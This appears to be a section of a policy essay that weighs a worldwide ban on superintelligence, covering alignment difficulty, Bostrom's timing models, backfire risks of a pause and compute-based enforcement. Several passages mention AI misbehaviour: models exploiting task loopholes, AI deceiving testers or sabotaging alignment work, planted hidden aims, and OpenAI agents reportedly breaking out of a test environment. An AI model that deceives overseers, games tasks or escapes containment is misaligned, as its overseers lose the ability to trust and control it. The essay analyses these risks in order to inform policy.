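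Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, has compared a ban to banning jet engines in 1920. Engineers had not yet built a jet, so nobody could have known what the rules should say. They later made jets safe by flying them and learning from the failures. In 1954 two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke apart in the air. Investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue, and manufacturers changed their designs.

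The usual answer is that people can learn from a failure this way only if they survive it. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. LeCun's side can reply that developers will build many weaker systems first and learn from their mistakes, as they have so far. The most important disagreement here is probably whether those lessons carry over to a system that can outwit its testers, and nobody can settle it in advance. The timing in the comparison also matters. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, so a ban in 1920 would have come nineteen years early. If Christiano is even roughly right, a ban on superintelligence today could be early by only a year or two.

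### Whether AI could solve the problem first

The premise that nobody will remove the risk in time depends on how hard alignment is and on how much time is left. Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that developers have not solved. Users can still write prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks instead of doing what developers intended. They argue that if the field cannot reliably prevent these failures, it is not on course to align a superintelligence.

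Estimates of the time left vary widely. The median respondent in the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* gave a 50% chance that, by 2033, AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said in a June 2026 interview summarised by Reed that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years.

The companies' main hope is to have AI do the alignment research. Developers would first train a system about as good as a human researcher and check that they could rely on it, or at least watch it closely enough to catch sabotage. They would then run many copies day and night to work out how to align a slightly stronger successor. That successor would work on aligning the next one, and so on up to superintelligence. Research that would take people decades might then take months.

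Christiano accepts that this is more or less the plan. He told Patel that better grading and fixes for known loopholes should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that rapidly improving AI systems will find the answer. Irving thinks the plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they would keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman.

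One of MIRI's two long-standing objections to using AI to solve alignment is that an AI able to do this would already be dangerous. The work requires deep insight into how minds pursue goals and how people could fail to notice those goals, and a system would need the same insight to deceive its developers. The developers would therefore have to align the AI before it could help them with alignment.

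Defenders answer that the early systems only have to be useful, not fully trustworthy. People get honest work out of employees they do not entirely trust by dividing up tasks, checking results and limiting access. These methods could plausibly work on systems near the human level, but they get harder to apply with every generation. And if each of ten successive handovers from one generation to the next has a 95% chance of passing on the right aims, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60%.

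The other objection is that people could not check the answer. When an AI system proves a theorem in a formal language, a computer can verify every step, but there is no such check for alignment. A method may look convincing and pass every test on weaker models, and still fail on the first system that can tell when people are testing it. Researchers can plant hidden aims in a model and see whether a new method finds them. This is real evidence, but planted faults may be much easier to find than ones that arose in training.

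I think neither objection shows that the hope must fail. The 59 safety leaders disagreed about whether it was a strategy or just a hope.

A halt would also leave room for automated research. Under the draft treaty, researchers could still use today's strongest systems for alignment work while frontier training stopped. They would lose the help of stronger models, but those models would also be the most dangerous to trust.

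### Why the ban would have to be global

If a superintelligence could cause human extinction, borders would give no protection from it, so most of this premise follows from the first. Scher and colleagues estimate that a partial halt would gain around six months if the United States stops alone and a couple of years if China joins it.

The six-month figure fits the evidence from 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. The estimate for a joint halt is harder to test because it depends on how quickly a third country could gather chips and researchers. Open-weight models would give that country a head start.

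A Chinese company that caught up with the frontier would still have to reach superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how long that would take. The company might also slow down, because it would no longer have a stronger American model to copy. But theft could shrink the gap with American companies to almost nothing. Constantin reports that, according to Christiano, "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms.

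A country that stops alone therefore gives up its lead for perhaps half a year of safety. Every developer can reason this way. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen even if he stayed out.

### Whether a ban would lower the total risk

A ban could fail, and the attempt could create dangers of its own. The total risk under a ban is

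h × r + (1 − h) × q + c,

where h is the chance that the ban holds until people can build superintelligence safely, r is the risk that remains even then, q is the risk if the ban breaks down, and c is whatever the ban itself adds, such as a war over enforcement. The ban is worth having on these grounds if the total is lower than the risk without one.

Suppose the risk without a ban is 10%, r is 2%, c is 1%, and q is 15%, because a ban that collapses might leave the field to less careful developers. The ban then lowers the total risk only if it has at least a 46% chance of holding. Now suppose, with Yudkowsky and Soares, that the risk without a ban is 95% and that a failed ban means certain extinction. A 7% chance of holding is then enough. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who are nearly certain of doom will support even a treaty that may well fail, while someone who puts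 the risk at 10% has good reason to ask first whether it would work.

The expert panel provides some indirect evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If progress is slow, the median expert puts the risk of such a catastrophe from AI at 2%, and regards AI as accounting for roughly 30% of the total risk. That implies a total risk of about 7%, or half the risk under rapid progress. The calculation is rough because medians do not combine exactly.

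In both cases about five percentage points come from causes other than AI. So these experts do not seem to expect rapid progress to protect people much from pandemics, wars or asteroids, as Kaplan hopes it will. But they compared fast progress with progress that happens to be slow. They did not consider governments forcing it to slow with inspectors and the threat of air strikes, so their forecasts support this premise only if enforcement adds little danger. The benefits people would lose by waiting are a separate drawback.

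### Risks that people accept elsewhere

Scher and colleagues say that governments routinely take strict measures against risks hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction, citing the nuclear industry as an example. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark is that a reactor should suffer serious core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation, or a 0.01% chance per year.

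Christiano's estimate of about 10% for the coming year is a thousand times the limit. A 10% risk spread evenly over the years to 2100 is about 0.14% a year, which is only 14 times the limit. The outcomes are hardly comparable, though, since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody.

Kaplan prefers a comparison with cars, which kill more than a million people a year but which almost nobody wants to ban. Multiplying the chance of extinction by the world's population gives an expected death toll that can be compared with deaths from cars. A 10% risk by 2100 works out at about 11 million expected deaths a year, ten times as many as cars cause, and even a 1% risk would roughly match cars. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, whereas society survives traffic deaths and can build safer cars.

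The premise is still too strong. Several governments keep nuclear arsenals that could kill a large part of humanity, and most of their citizens tolerate them. Nuclear power regulators can also calculate risks from the failure rates of pumps and valves, while estimates of the risk from superintelligence rest on opinion. A regulator who demanded proof that the risk was no more than 1 in 10,000 would never approve any technology whose dangers experts could only guess at.

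### What the argument needs

The case for a ban does not require near-certainty about extinction. A chance of a few per cent would justify a great deal, provided that the ban is likely to hold. Nor does the case need the comparison with other industries, which is a quick way to argue that the risk outweighs what a ban would sacrifice. Without it, a supporter has to weigh the two directly. Someone who doubts that the ban must be global could still want a national one, but the gap with China suggests that it would gain little time.

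The argument depends most on the claims that nobody will remove the risk in time and that a ban would lower it. Many people who are badly frightened of AI doubt one or the other. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* that AI could soon develop faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing development, but they did not ask for a ban. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though some of them may accept only a short pause.

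Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now and wait until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He argues that a company with poor security cannot safely slow down later, because a rival could steal its models and race ahead. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Constantin's source, that few people share this view. Supporters of a ban have to show that such a pause would be too short and that governments could sustain a much longer one.

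## The case against a ban: what waiting costs and how a pause can backfire

About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that worked as its makers intended might prevent many of these deaths, so a ban that delayed it would lead to deaths that could have been avoided, even if it also prevented a catastrophe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how large a risk of extinction people should accept to avoid those deaths. His answer shocked some readers who knew him as one of the first philosophers to warn that AI could wipe out humanity.

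Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with advanced heart disease, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient faces a small risk of death each day and will probably die within months. The operation could kill the patient at once or give them many more years of life. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that people now alive will all die without it too.

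### How much risk a longer life is worth

In Bostrom's simplest model, people choose between launching a superintelligence today and never launching one. Let m₀ be a person's chance of dying each year without it and m₁ the chance after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. If the yearly chance of death stays constant, life expectancy is 1/m, so a person can expect q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years without superintelligence. A launch that has a probability x of killing everyone at once gives (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better when

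(1 − x) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀, which means x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

Bostrom puts the average remaining life without superintelligence at 40 years, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median person is a little over 30. He supposes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

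| Life expectancy without and with superintelligence | Quality of life afterwards | Calculation | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 1,400 years | Same | 1 − 40/1,400 | 97% |
| 40 and 60 years | Same | 1 − 40/60 | 33% |
| 40 and 60 years | Twice as good | 1 − 40/(2 × 60) | 67% |

In Bostrom's model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, launching a superintelligence that cures ageing raises average life expectancy even if it is 96% likely to kill everyone. If it adds only 20 years of life, launching it raises life expectancy only if that risk is below a third. Bostrom has since said in the paper's LessWrong discussion that he does not mean a 97% risk is "acceptable". The model shows only how high the risk can go before life expectancy starts to fall, and it leaves out many other considerations.

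### How long to wait for safety

A choice between now and never also leaves out the option that most supporters of a ban want, which is to wait until superintelligence is safer. Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall by a fixed fraction each year as safety research advances. If p is the risk at a given moment and r the rate at which it falls, a short wait removes risk at a rate of r × p. The wait also costs lives, because people who would have survived a launch die in the meantime. That cost is (1 − p) × m₀, minus a small allowance, m₁, for the life that people enjoy while they wait. The two sides balance, and waiting stops being worthwhile, when the risk has fallen to

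p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

With 40 years of life left and a risk that falls by 10% a year, this comes to about 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is therefore only eight months.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
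| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's table mistakenly has 14.3 years where this one has 31, an error a LessWrong reader found by rebuilding the model.) Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research achieves nothing, people gain nothing by waiting, and if it works very fast, a short wait gets them most of the benefit.

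Assuming a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year, overstates how many people would die during a short wait, because most people have decades to live. About 170,000 people die each day, which comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76% of the world's population. Using the actual rate in the formula raises the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year from eight months to about eleven years. The exact figure would be somewhat lower, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, someone who cares only about people now alive could reasonably support a pause of most of a decade.

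Bostrom tests several other changes, including discounting the future, so that a year of life counts for less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. This lowers the highest risk worth taking in the choice between now and never from 97% to 44%, and lengthens the wait in the timing model from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after a launch would be twice as good, the best choice goes back to launching immediately.

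Many people are also averse to risk. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. When Bostrom models this aversion using estimates from health economics, the optimal wait becomes 1.1 years for a starting risk of 20% and 8.4 years for a starting risk of 50%. Even with this caution built in, the optimal launch after 8.4 years still carries about a 21% risk of killing everyone.

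People would also disagree about when to launch. If the risk falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years to live is best off waiting until it reaches 48%, while someone with sixty years to live is best off waiting until it reaches 13%. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a society that prioritizes its worst-off members should launch sooner.

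### Reaching AGI first and pausing afterwards

Bostrom doubts that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study the system itself, test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their research. In his fuller model, the risk falls by only 5% or 10% a year before AGI arrives. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that.

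With these numbers, a pause of 1.3 years after AGI arrives roughly halves the risk. Research before AGI, at 5% a year, would take almost 13 years to do the same. If AGI is five years away and the risk is now 50%, the best pause after it arrives is 1.3 years. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, they would do best to skip the five years and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The draft treaty would do the opposite by stopping developers well before they reached AGI.

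He also considers tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail than a safe one. Developers would launch early after a run of passes and keep working after failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait by a year and a half and cuts the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years, at slightly higher risk. A rule that responds to evidence does better than any date fixed in advance, which also favours a conditional ban over a permanent one.

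The plan assumes that the danger begins at launch, but the OpenAI agents that broke out in July 2026 were still in a test environment. If an AGI can escape from its developers' computers or deceive its testers, the months when they learn most from it are also very dangerous. MIRI's researchers make a similar objection to using AI to solve alignment, arguing that a system able to help would already be a threat.

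A pause also requires someone able to sustain it. Bostrom's preferred version has the leading developer spend its own lead on extra precautions, which requires no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he acknowledges that such leads last only a few months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a rival six months behind and finds that the leader can pause alone for about 12 months before being overtaken. That figure largely reflects the catch-up time built into the model, and even if it is right, it falls short of 1.3 years. If the United States and China were level, Bostrom suggests, they could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle. His alternative to a ban may therefore need some of the same inspections as a ban.

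### Whether only people now alive count

All of Bostrom's results are based on a person-affecting view, which in his version counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, extinction is only as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. An impersonal view also counts the future generations who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

The answer is very different if the aim is for humanity to survive, because then only threats to the whole species count, not ordinary deaths. If causes other than AI have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, people with this aim should wait until the risk from superintelligence has fallen to about 0.9%, compared with 19% in the person-affecting model. If that risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait is 29 years.

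A much smaller sacrifice for future generations also lengthens the best wait considerably. The LessWrong reader who rebuilt the model assumed people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. People could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%.

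Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks the person-affecting view is a bad basis for public decisions. He argues that if earlier generations had adopted it, they would have risked everything for very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also criticizes the paper for presenting the surgery comparison as fact without saying that it holds only on this view. The comparison is flawed in this respect, because a patient's death in surgery, unlike human extinction, does not prevent all future generations from existing.

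Bostrom replied that he does not hold the view all things considered. He treats it as one of several views in a "moral parliament" and thinks it is worth knowing what each implies. He added that governments spend far more on their living citizens than on people who may exist in the distant future. Another commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people, asked without further explanation, did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. That seems right, and the 11-year result shows that even weak concern for future people is enough to change the advice.

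The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He expects that ordinary people would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Jan Kulveit, another critic on LessWrong, adds that people want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense to them. Bostrom replies that people love their parents too, which favours an earlier launch and may cancel out the effect of their concern for their children. He put off discussing the wish for the world to continue until a later paper, which he may never write.

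Häggström also points out that the paper doesn't address consent. A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, but a company that launches a superintelligence chooses for everyone. He would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom replied to a similar point from Kulveit that one can work out the consequences of a decision without settling who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds to a patient. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't give any company or government permission to act on it.

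Häggström fears that people will act on it anyway. He accuses Bostrom of writing a paper that encourages a rush to superintelligence while leaving himself room to say, if anyone objects, that he was only exploring one moral view. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper in this way, Bostrom agreed this was plausible.

The model also leaves out some outcomes. A few rich people might keep the longer lives for themselves, in which case the average person would gain almost nothing. Rulers who controlled a superintelligence might treat everyone else so badly that death would be preferable. But Bostrom also notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make a higher chance of misalignment tolerable. Better medicine could also stop people dying of old age without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that they could then wait much longer. In the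 scenario with a 50% starting risk and AGI five years away, lowering the death rate to the level he assumes after launch lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

### Barnett's argument from near-term benefits

Many people reject Bostrom's conclusion because they give great weight to the future. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) argues against this reasoning. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in 20 years, so he sees no reason to trust forecasts of how delaying AI will affect the next billion years. He would judge AI policy like other policies, mainly by its foreseeable effects on people alive today, such as better medicine and greater wealth.

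Barnett also thinks extinction caused by AI differs from extinction caused by an asteroid. An asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth, but AI systems that killed humanity would probably survive and might build a civilisation of their own. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", a disaster for eight billion people that would not leave the future empty. Someone who doubts that the AI civilisation would contain anything valuable could still consider that future empty. The usual reason for this doubt is that machines cannot be conscious, which Barnett considers a confusion. But conscious machines could still have cruel or pointless aims, and a commenter replied that he would not want those future lives to be full of torture.

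If only people alive today count, the decision depends on how much each year of delay reduces the risk. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people who might otherwise have lived would die in the meantime. At 170,000 deaths a day, the number is closer to 620 million, but his argument still holds.

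By the same figures, a year of delay leads to about 62 million extra deaths at most, assuming superintelligence would prevent every death from its first day. One percentage point of extinction risk equals about 82 million expected deaths. On that assumption, a delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by about three-quarters of a point for each year it lasts. A ten-year halt that cut the risk from 10% to 2% would do slightly better than that. A thirty-year halt would have to cut the risk by about 23 points, which is impossible if it is only 10% to begin with. Since the draft treaty might last for decades, its supporters need either a high estimate of the risk or some concern for people not yet born to justify it on this basis.

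Barnett believes that delay would achieve very little. He considers the chance of extinction very low, and he argues that cars, aircraft and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. LeCun makes a similar argument about jet engines. One reply to both is that people cannot learn from a failure that kills them. A commenter called titotal also objected that if society becomes safer by adapting to each new system, faster progress leaves less time to adapt, so the argument supports steady development better than acceleration.

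Barnett also wrote in January that he saw no empirical basis for thinking that current models' good behaviour was deceptive. The OpenAI breakout six months later weakens the claim that models reliably stay within the limits people set for them, though it does not show that those agents were pretending to be aligned.

### How a pause can backfire

Besides causing delay, an attempt to stop AI could make it more dangerous. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. One LessWrong reader dismissed most of the list as straw men, arguing that many of the entries describe a pause that failed. Several do, but no ban is certain to succeed, so a government deciding whether to try one has to consider what happens if it fails.

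#### Work moves to less careful developers

When one country stops, its researchers, investors and customers can go to another. The developers who continue will tend to be those who care least about the rules, so the average developer becomes less careful even if less work is done overall. An exemption for national security would move work from companies to the military. Bostrom expects military projects to focus more on destructive uses, have less public oversight and perhaps be worse at alignment. They would also raise the risk of a coup.

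This objection is serious for a ban in one country but weaker for a worldwide ban that covers armies as well as companies. Bostrom accepts that an international prohibition with effective verification might avoid the shift to the military. The draft treaty would bind governments too, so its success would depend largely on whether inspectors could find covert projects. However, the apparatus used to enforce a ban tightly could become a tool of repression.

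#### Hardware and methods pile up

A ban on large training runs does not by itself stop engineers from making better chips or researchers from finding better methods. These improvements would accumulate during the ban, and developers could use them all at once when it ended or collapsed. AI systems could then improve much more in one step than they would have in any single step without the ban, and society would have had no experience with the systems in between.

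If methods keep improving threefold each year, then after five years a given amount of compute would do the work of 243 times as much today, and better chips would add to this. In Bostrom's extreme case, the ban holds until people can build a dangerous system on ordinary consumer hardware, and by then nobody can control it.

The draft treaty's restrictions on research and chip production are meant to prevent this, which is one reason they are so broad. They would have to work very well, because even if they slowed the improvement in methods to 30% a year, the same amount of compute would go about 190 times as far after twenty years. Supporters can also answer that governments could lift a ban in small steps, raising the limit on training and testing the new systems each time, so that developers didn't use all the accumulated improvements at once. That works if governments choose to end the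 ban, but if it breaks down because a major country leaves, the others will have little reason to go slowly.

#### The pause comes too early

If governments halt AI and no danger appears, people may conclude that the halt was pointless and refuse another when one is needed. Warnings that governments ignore can have the same effect if no catastrophe follows. An early pause may also achieve less than a later one, because researchers cannot yet study the systems that will be dangerous.

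AI companies did not adopt the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter asked for, and no catastrophe followed. This does not seem to have discredited later warnings, since many people still signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence and the 2026 appeal from employees of AI companies. But this was only a partial test, because no government imposed a halt in 2023 and nobody knows how voters would have reacted to the cost of one.

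The reader who criticised Bostrom's list accepts that a pause in 2023 might have been too early but doubts that one in 2026 would be. Supporters can add that pausing too late is the worse mistake, because a country that pauses too early loses time and some political goodwill but may not get another chance if it waits too long. Bostrom recommends pausing at the best moment, but that moment is hard to recognise when nobody knows what a model can do until it exists.

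#### Existing dangers last longer

People can already misuse current AI systems, and a pause lengthens the time before anything better can protect them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sets out the trade-off in a model of a developer that pauses and then resumes its old path. During the pause, new training adds no danger but existing systems still do. A pause of δ months lowers the total hazard by

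v × (1 − e^(−mδ))/m,

where m is the monthly rate at which safety knowledge grows and v is the hazard that the first month of the pause saves, after subtracting the danger from existing systems. If knowledge grows at 5% a month, a pause of 24 months saves only 14 times as much as the first month. If research makes no progress, v is negative and the pause simply adds danger.

A ban therefore has to come with productive safety research, which the draft treaty would still allow on existing models. Supporters of a ban also doubt that a more advanced AI would protect people, since it could just as easily be a new threat until alignment is solved.

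#### A temporary halt becomes permanent

Bostrom's last worry is that a short moratorium could turn into a permanent ban that nobody intended. People tend to put off a frightening step when it is close, even if they agreed to it when it was far away. He compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps hesitating at the edge of the cold water. The officials in charge may also always be people who can wait because they are neither very old nor very ill. Each new group could then postpone the launch again for reasons that seem sensible at the time.

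Competition would normally end such delays, because someone would eventually go ahead. A successful worldwide ban would remove that pressure, so the better it works, the more likely it is to last too long. Humanity could then permanently lose the benefits of superintelligence, including cures that might have saved everyone who died during the ban.

Most supporters of a conditional ban say they do not want it to be permanent. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. A ban that lasts too long is also easier to correct than extinction, since a later generation can repeal it. Yet under the draft treaty, either Washington or Beijing could keep the ban in force after the danger had passed. A clause that ended the treaty unless members renewed it every ten years would make a permanent ban less likely, but would also give each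 government a regular opportunity to let the ban lapse too soon.

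## Whether a ban can hold when training knowledge is public

A ban can outlast its purpose only if governments can enforce it, and many people doubt that they could. Companies and universities have published most of the basic methods for training large models, and anyone can download capable models. But building a frontier model also takes a great many chips and practical know-how that companies keep to themselves, though starting from the weights of an existing model saves much of the work.

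### Methods, know-how, weights and chips

Methods are the easiest of these to obtain. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek described in detail how they trained Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind the two models and goes back to the papers that introduced them. (Peter Barnett works at MIRI and is not the Matthew Barnett who argues against delay.) A treaty cannot withdraw those papers, so any competent team could still read them under a ban.

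Unpublished know-how is scarcer, and much of it concerns training at large scale. Large training runs fail in ways that small ones do not, because calculations become unstable or memory runs out. Patel and Han (2026) argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that many advances in model design were valuable mainly because they made larger runs workable. Few people have this know-how. Scher and colleagues estimate that tens of thousands of people could help advance the frontier, though their figures range from a few thousand, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer.

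Secrecy protects this know-how only for a while. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI suggests that a group without access to company secrets might be several months behind the frontier. He also notes that the secrets are hard to guard because they are often small pieces of knowledge. If Christiano is right about the recent break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic, outsiders may already have some of this knowledge.

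The weights of strong models are freely available. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October and ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the strongest open model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Someone who has the weights still has to find a way to make the model much more capable.

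Chips are the hardest to get, because so few companies can make them. Miotti, who thinks governments could enforce a ban, points out that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced AI chips, that only ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines needed to make them, and that most of the designs come from Nvidia. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that just three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. They think a secret factory for frontier chips isn't feasible today and probably won't be for some years.

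#### Training over the internet

A ban that relies on controlling chips is easiest to enforce when developers need thousands of them in one building. Researchers have been weakening that requirement with methods for training a model across many sites that exchange data only occasionally. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes networks with no central control that reorganise and keep running when some chips drop out. A regulator could not stop such a training run by closing one site. No project was fully decentralised at the time, and the largest models trained this way had about 10 billion weights.

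Less than a year later, *Covenant-72B* (2026) reported a model with 72 billion weights, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Participants could join and leave as they liked, and the organisers did not have to trust them. The model performed about as well as models of similar scale from conventional data centres. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, the run took

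6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is about half of the draft treaty's upper limit. Bengio and colleagues report that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, which would make them at least 200 times bigger.

The researcher Mueller, the strongest sceptic cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computers. The paper is more cautious, but warns that frontier training could become undetectable within a decade if distributed methods keep improving. *Covenant-72B* is not a good model for a secret effort, because police can easily join a project that is open to strangers. A government that linked several hidden sites of its own would be harder to catch.

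*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers what governments could do about this. They could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the number of chips that people may own without inspection, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Lowering the chip limit would mean inspecting many more buildings, and a skilled adversary might be able to disguise the traffic.

### How a fixed limit weakens

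The limits in the draft treaty count operations, but the danger comes from what a model can do. Suppose that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year. The time until a run of 10²² FLOP can achieve what used to take 10²⁴ is

t = ln(100) / ln(r) years.

With r = 3, in about 4.2 years a training run small enough to need no approval under the treaty could produce a model that would be illegal to train today.

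The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho raised his estimate to about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate lies between 2 and 50. The new estimate includes training after the main run, which the older study left out, and improvements in data. Ho warns that it is shaky, because companies rarely disclose their compute use and developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models directly and also found a median of about tenfold, but individual results ranged from 2 to 400 and the researchers call the method quite unreliable.

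The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how quickly the minimum compute needed to match an existing capability fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median across capability levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

The newest and lowest estimate comes from a September 2026 experiment by Patel and Han. They trained small models from scratch with the public methods and public data of different years between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP for each model. The compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of only 1.57 a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs progress from 2012 to 2023 and gives an intermediate estimate, a factor of about 2.1 a year.

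| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP to become 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models only | 1.57-fold | 10.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 6.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 2.0 years (6.6 to 1.2) |
| MIRI, median and weighted average | 16-fold and 60-fold | 1.7 and 1.1 years |

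The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. Patel and Han tested models too small to benefit from methods that help mainly at large scale, and they left out synthetic data, which other models generate. MIRI measured how fast followers catch up, and followers can use distillation, which cannot take anyone past the frontier. A ban that began before anyone had built a dangerous model would therefore probably face a slower fall than MIRI's estimate, while a later ban might face a fall close to that estimate.

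The price of using a model, which these figures don't measure, also falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops five- to tenfold a year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. After removing those effects, it attributes a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms. A company can make a model cheaper to run without making the next one cheaper to train, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, argues that figures for use and training should not be treated as the same quantity. The threefold figure therefore may not confirm the 2024 training estimate.

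#### What sixteen chips can do

The treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s without inspection. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, as in the earlier calculation, and they run without a break for a year, the total is

16 × 10¹⁵ × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

With a more precise number format and chips that are busy 40% of the time, the total would be about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Both figures are far above the 10²² FLOP that a developer may use without approval, so a year-long run would be illegal, but no inspector would be on site to notice it. The higher of the two is about the size of the *Covenant-72B* run, an eighth of what DeepSeek-R1 needed, and a two-hundredth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

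If training methods became three times as efficient each year, it would take 4.8 years before a year of training on the same 16 chips would match today's 10²⁶ FLOP run. At a tenfold yearly improvement it would take 2.3 years, and at Patel and Han's rate almost 12. These times are somewhat too short, because 16 chips don't have enough memory to train a very large model, so the builder would have to train a smaller one.

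Governments could respond by lowering the limit on chips as well as the limit on training. If training efficiency tripled every year, one H100 would do the work of 16 after two and a half years, so the treaty would have to track individual chips.

### Whether invention needs large computers

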